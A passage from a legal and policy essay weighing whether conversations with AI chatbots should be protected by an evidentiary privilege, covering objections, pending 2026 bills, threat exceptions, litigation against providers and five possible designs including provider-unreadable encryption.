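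People may be candid with a chatbot partly because they are talking to a machine. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. If people hold back mainly because they fear another person's judgment, a chatbot removes that fear without any change in the law.

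OpenAI could test the premise better than anyone else. The 2025 preservation order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, so the company could compare how often each group raised sensitive subjects before and after the order became widely known. The comparison would be imperfect because office workers and home users discuss different things, but it would still give legislators better evidence than they have now. An outside researcher should run the study, since OpenAI has a reason to publish only a result that supports its proposal.

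### Access to help and parity

The argument from access holds even if a privilege would not change what people type. Critics of *Heppner* have pointed out that people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a professional may lose the confidentiality that paying clients keep, and the same is true of people who can't afford a therapist. The Supreme Court's concern in *Jaffee* for clients of modest means supports the comparison.

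Robbins accepts that cost and stigma lead people to chatbots. He thinks this shows a gap in health and legal services that a rule of evidence won't close. But Nora's custody hearing will take place long before anyone closes that gap, and his response offers her little in the meantime.

A better objection is that keeping chatbot conversations as secret as therapy sessions would not give users the same care. A therapist treating Nora would need a license, could lose it for misconduct, and might have to act if she were in danger. Giving a chatbot company the secrecy without those duties would copy only the part of the arrangement that burdens the company least. A legislature that took parity with therapy seriously would impose some of the duties too.

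### Robbins's case against a privilege

Robbins argues that recognized privileges share four elements: a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He finds none of them in conversations with AI. Software cannot hold a license or face discipline, and companies can rewrite their terms of service.

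The second element is less universal than he suggests. Spouses have a privilege for confidential communications, but a wife who repeats her husband's secret to a friend violates no professional code. Anthropic can also owe users duties, even though Claude cannot. A legislature could require providers to keep chats confidential, forbid them to use the chats for advertising, and let users sue providers that break these rules. The absence of duties is therefore a good argument against judges creating an AI privilege, since they can't write such a code, but a weaker argument against a statute that creates the duties first.

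Robbins is more persuasive about scope. People ask a chatbot about recipes, taxes and grief, often in the same conversation. He calls filters such as a "legal mode" or "therapy mode" that providers could offer brittle, and he expects people to choose whichever label protects them. An executive could plan a price increase in legal mode and claim that the whole session was a request for legal advice. Courts already deal with this problem when companies copy a lawyer on business emails, but with an AI privilege they would face it in far more conversations.

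He also worries that parties will use chatbots to shield evidence from disclosure. Under existing law, giving an old document to a lawyer does not make it privileged, and the same rule could apply to documents uploaded to a chatbot. The concern is more serious for new material, because if a company's managers did their thinking in a privileged chatbot instead of in email, there would be no older document to find.

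The most serious drawback of an AI privilege is the loss of evidence. Robbins thinks the privilege would mainly protect providers from scrutiny, and that regulators need access to model interactions to keep these systems safe. A sample of chat transcripts can reveal the same failure among thousands of users, while a human therapist's notes rarely show how so many patients fared.

### Confidentiality without a privilege

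Robbins instead proposes that legislatures make rules for settings where people predictably reveal sensitive things, such as crisis support. Providers would keep less data, store it securely and submit to independent audits. Regulators could punish a company that falsely described its chats as privileged. Judges could still order disclosure in serious cases, using private review and redaction.

Several states were considering parts of this program in early 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), a survey of state proposals, lists data security rules in Florida, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, and limits on sharing data in Florida, New York and Utah. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion article in *The Hill*, calls for a chatbot version of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A law modeled on HIPAA would give only modest protection in litigation, though, because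 HIPAA permits disclosure under a court order or a qualifying subpoena.

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9619, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in July 2026 (Fairplay, *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, 2026). It would bar providers from selling chat logs or using them to target advertisements, and from training on adults' chats without consent. Users could demand a copy of their logs or have them deleted. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model for the bill, argues that chatbots are "products, not people" and that companies should answer for the harm they cause.

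One clause resembles a privilege against the state. A "Government entity" could compel a provider to produce chats only with a warrant under the federal wiretap statute, which normally requires investigators to show that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. EPIC describes the clause as a limit on law enforcement, but the bill does not define "Government entity". If the term is read broadly, a safety regulator investigating a series of suicides could not demand the transcripts, because wiretap orders are for investigating crimes. The bill preserves the document-gathering powers that state attorneys general have under their states' laws when they sue to enforce the bill, but it doesn't mention the offices that receive incident reports in California and New York.

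Private litigants would keep their present access to chats, so the bill would protect Nora's chats from the government but not from her former husband. An injured user could sue the provider without proving negligence. The bill would also forbid providers from claiming that chats are confidential, which would make Wigmore's first condition even harder to meet.

### Threats of violence and suicide

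An exception for threats can allow a provider to warn somebody, or it can allow a court to use the conversation as evidence afterward. Altman's exceptions allow the warning. In *Jaffee* the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that the privilege must sometimes give way when only disclosure by the therapist can avert a serious threat, but it did not explain whether the therapist could then testify.

Federal appeals courts disagree on that question. The Tenth Circuit accepted a narrow exception for dangerous patients in *United States v. Glass* (1998). The Ninth Circuit rejected one in *United States v. Chase* (2003), so a therapist there may warn the police about a patient and still be unable to testify against him in a federal criminal trial. If courts applied the Ninth Circuit's rule to chatbots, OpenAI could still have warned the police about Darren Zhou's plans to harm his former girlfriend,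 but prosecutors might have had to prove their case without the chats. Losing that evidence seems tolerable when the warning prevents the attack, but it is much harder to accept when nobody gave a warning and investigators are trying to find out why.

Arizona's exception also covers danger to oneself. An AI privilege with the same exception would fail to cover many of the conversations that supporters most want to protect. Suppose Nora told the chatbot that she wanted to die, and later recovered. Her former husband could argue that the exception entitled him to see that conversation. A narrower rule could let the provider contact a crisis service or a relative and still keep the chat out of unrelated lawsuits.

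### Who holds the privilege when someone sues the provider

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* assumes that the privilege would belong to the user, and asks whether the provider should be able, or even required, to assert it for the user. Lawyers must assert privilege for absent clients, but a provider that did so as a defendant would be withholding evidence against itself.

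A user-held privilege would also help a provider by keeping evidence of similar cases out of court. Parents who sue over a child's death might be able to waive the privilege for that child, but not for other people's children. They could use their own child's conversation, but they could not compel the provider to hand over the thousand similar ones that would prove it had known about the problem, so each family's case would look like an isolated accident.

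Attorney-client privilege offers a partial solution. When a client sues a lawyer for malpractice, neither of them can use the privilege to hide the conversations in dispute. An AI statute could similarly exempt relevant transcripts from the privilege when someone claims that the system caused harm. This exception would have to go further than the malpractice rule and cover victims who never used the chatbot, such as the Tumbler Ridge families.

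Such a rule could still protect the user. The judge could confine the transcript to that lawsuit, forbid anyone to use it against the user elsewhere, and release other users' conversations only in de-identified form. If the provider quoted part of a conversation in its defense, the other side should get the rest of the material on the same point. With these conditions, the rule would do little to discourage candor, since few people consider whether a stranger might sue a chatbot's maker when they decide what to tell it.

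OpenAI's arguments in court are a reason to write the rule into the statute. While Altman was asking for the protection that doctors' patients have, the company's lawyers argued that users had agreed to disclosure. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that in November 2026 OpenAI also argued that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. This does not prove that Altman is insincere, because he is describing the law he wants and the lawyers are working with the law that exists. But if OpenAI obtained both the privilege and the First Amendment protection, an injured person would lack the evidence and the legal claim needed to sue the company.

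### Five designs

A broad user privilege would cover every conversation between a person and an AI system. It would be the easiest version for users to understand, and nobody would have to sort chats by subject. It would also protect a great deal that there is no good reason to keep secret, and a carelessly drafted statute could extend it to companies. American law lets corporations hold attorney-client privilege. If the statute did not limit "user" to human beings acting for themselves, Anthropic could argue that it was the user in its own safety tests and withhold the transcripts.

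A privilege limited by purpose, like Arizona's, would cover requests for legal, medical or spiritual help. It follows existing law more closely but requires sorting conversations by purpose, which Robbins thinks is unworkable. A legislature could reduce the difficulty by protecting only products that meet set standards, such as a crisis service that keeps few records and has clinicians on call. Ward likewise thinks courts might protect a chatbot that a doctor or therapist has adopted for patients. Nora uses a general-purpose chatbot, so neither version would help her.

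Under a qualified privilege, a judge would weigh the user's privacy against the opponent's need. The Supreme Court rejected this approach for therapists in *Jaffee*, because a patient who can't predict the judge's decision would not be much reassured by the privilege. That objection is weaker for chatbots if most users never think about the rule. A qualified privilege could still protect those users by making the opponent prove a need before seeing anything, whereas ordinary discovery usually starts from relevance. But litigating the privilege would be expensive, and a litigant without a lawyer might not know how to argue about it.

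Investigator access with limits on later use would extend the rules for cockpit recordings to transcripts connected with an incident. This design does more to prevent incidents than the others, but it does not help Nora, because no agency is investigating her divorce.

The fifth design uses engineering to leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over. The provider can run a model on the user's own device or inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates data during processing so that the operator can't read it. Altman's essay promised features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees", and Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* connects the campaign for a privilege with the idea of encrypting ChatGPT.

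The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a copy on the user's device can still be obtained, as can anything that leaves the protected environment for account history, outside tools or human safety review. Safety review conflicts directly with this protection because OpenAI can't warn anyone about a conversation it can't read. It would need software inside the protected environment to release flagged chats, and a government could later demand that the software flag more of them. The same software could report the number of dangerous conversations, but outsiders would have no transcripts to check that number against.

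The table compares the designs on four sets of records. It assumes that the law applied in each case, that users or their estates did not consent, and that the statute had no special rule for suits against providers.

| Design | Copyright case: 20 million logs | *Heppner*: reports found at his home | Tumbler Ridge: the shooter's chats | Anthropic investigation: test transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
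| Broad user privilege | All of them | All, unless the crime-fraud exception applied | All, unless an exception for threats applied | None, if only people using AI for themselves count as users; possibly all, if companies do |
| Privilege limited by purpose | Legal, medical and similar chats, after costly sorting | Most, because he wanted legal analysis | Conversations seeking help with her mental health, but probably not those about violence | None, except sessions in which someone sought legal advice |
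| Qualified privilege | Probably few, since the judges had already weighed privacy against need | Uncertain; prosecutors would have to show why they needed them | Little of what bears on the attack or ChatGPT's replies | None |
| Investigator access with limits on later use | Most raw logs, though a neutral expert could report totals | None, because police found his own copies | Irrelevant parts from the families, and most of the text from the public | Engineers' analysis for the agency, but not the transcripts |
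| Provider cannot read chats | All, from the publishers and OpenAI alike | None, because he had kept copies | All, unless police found a copy on her devices | None, because Anthropic must read its own tests |

The Tumbler Ridge column probably understates the effect of the fifth design. If OpenAI had been unable to read the chats and had no software to flag them, it would not have banned the account in June 2025, and there would be no moderation records of what its staff knew. Under a privilege, the transcript still exists, so a judge can order its release if the user consents or an exception applies.

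Companies can adopt the fifth design without a legislature's approval. If lawmakers want injured people and investigators to have any access to these conversations, they will have to decide what providers must be able to recover before companies finish building systems that make recovery impossible. Providers could keep a copy encrypted with a key that the user holds, with a second key that a court could release after a death or serious injury. Security engineers have long warned that stored keys attract thieves, and a stolen key would expose the conversations of people who were never involved in a court case.
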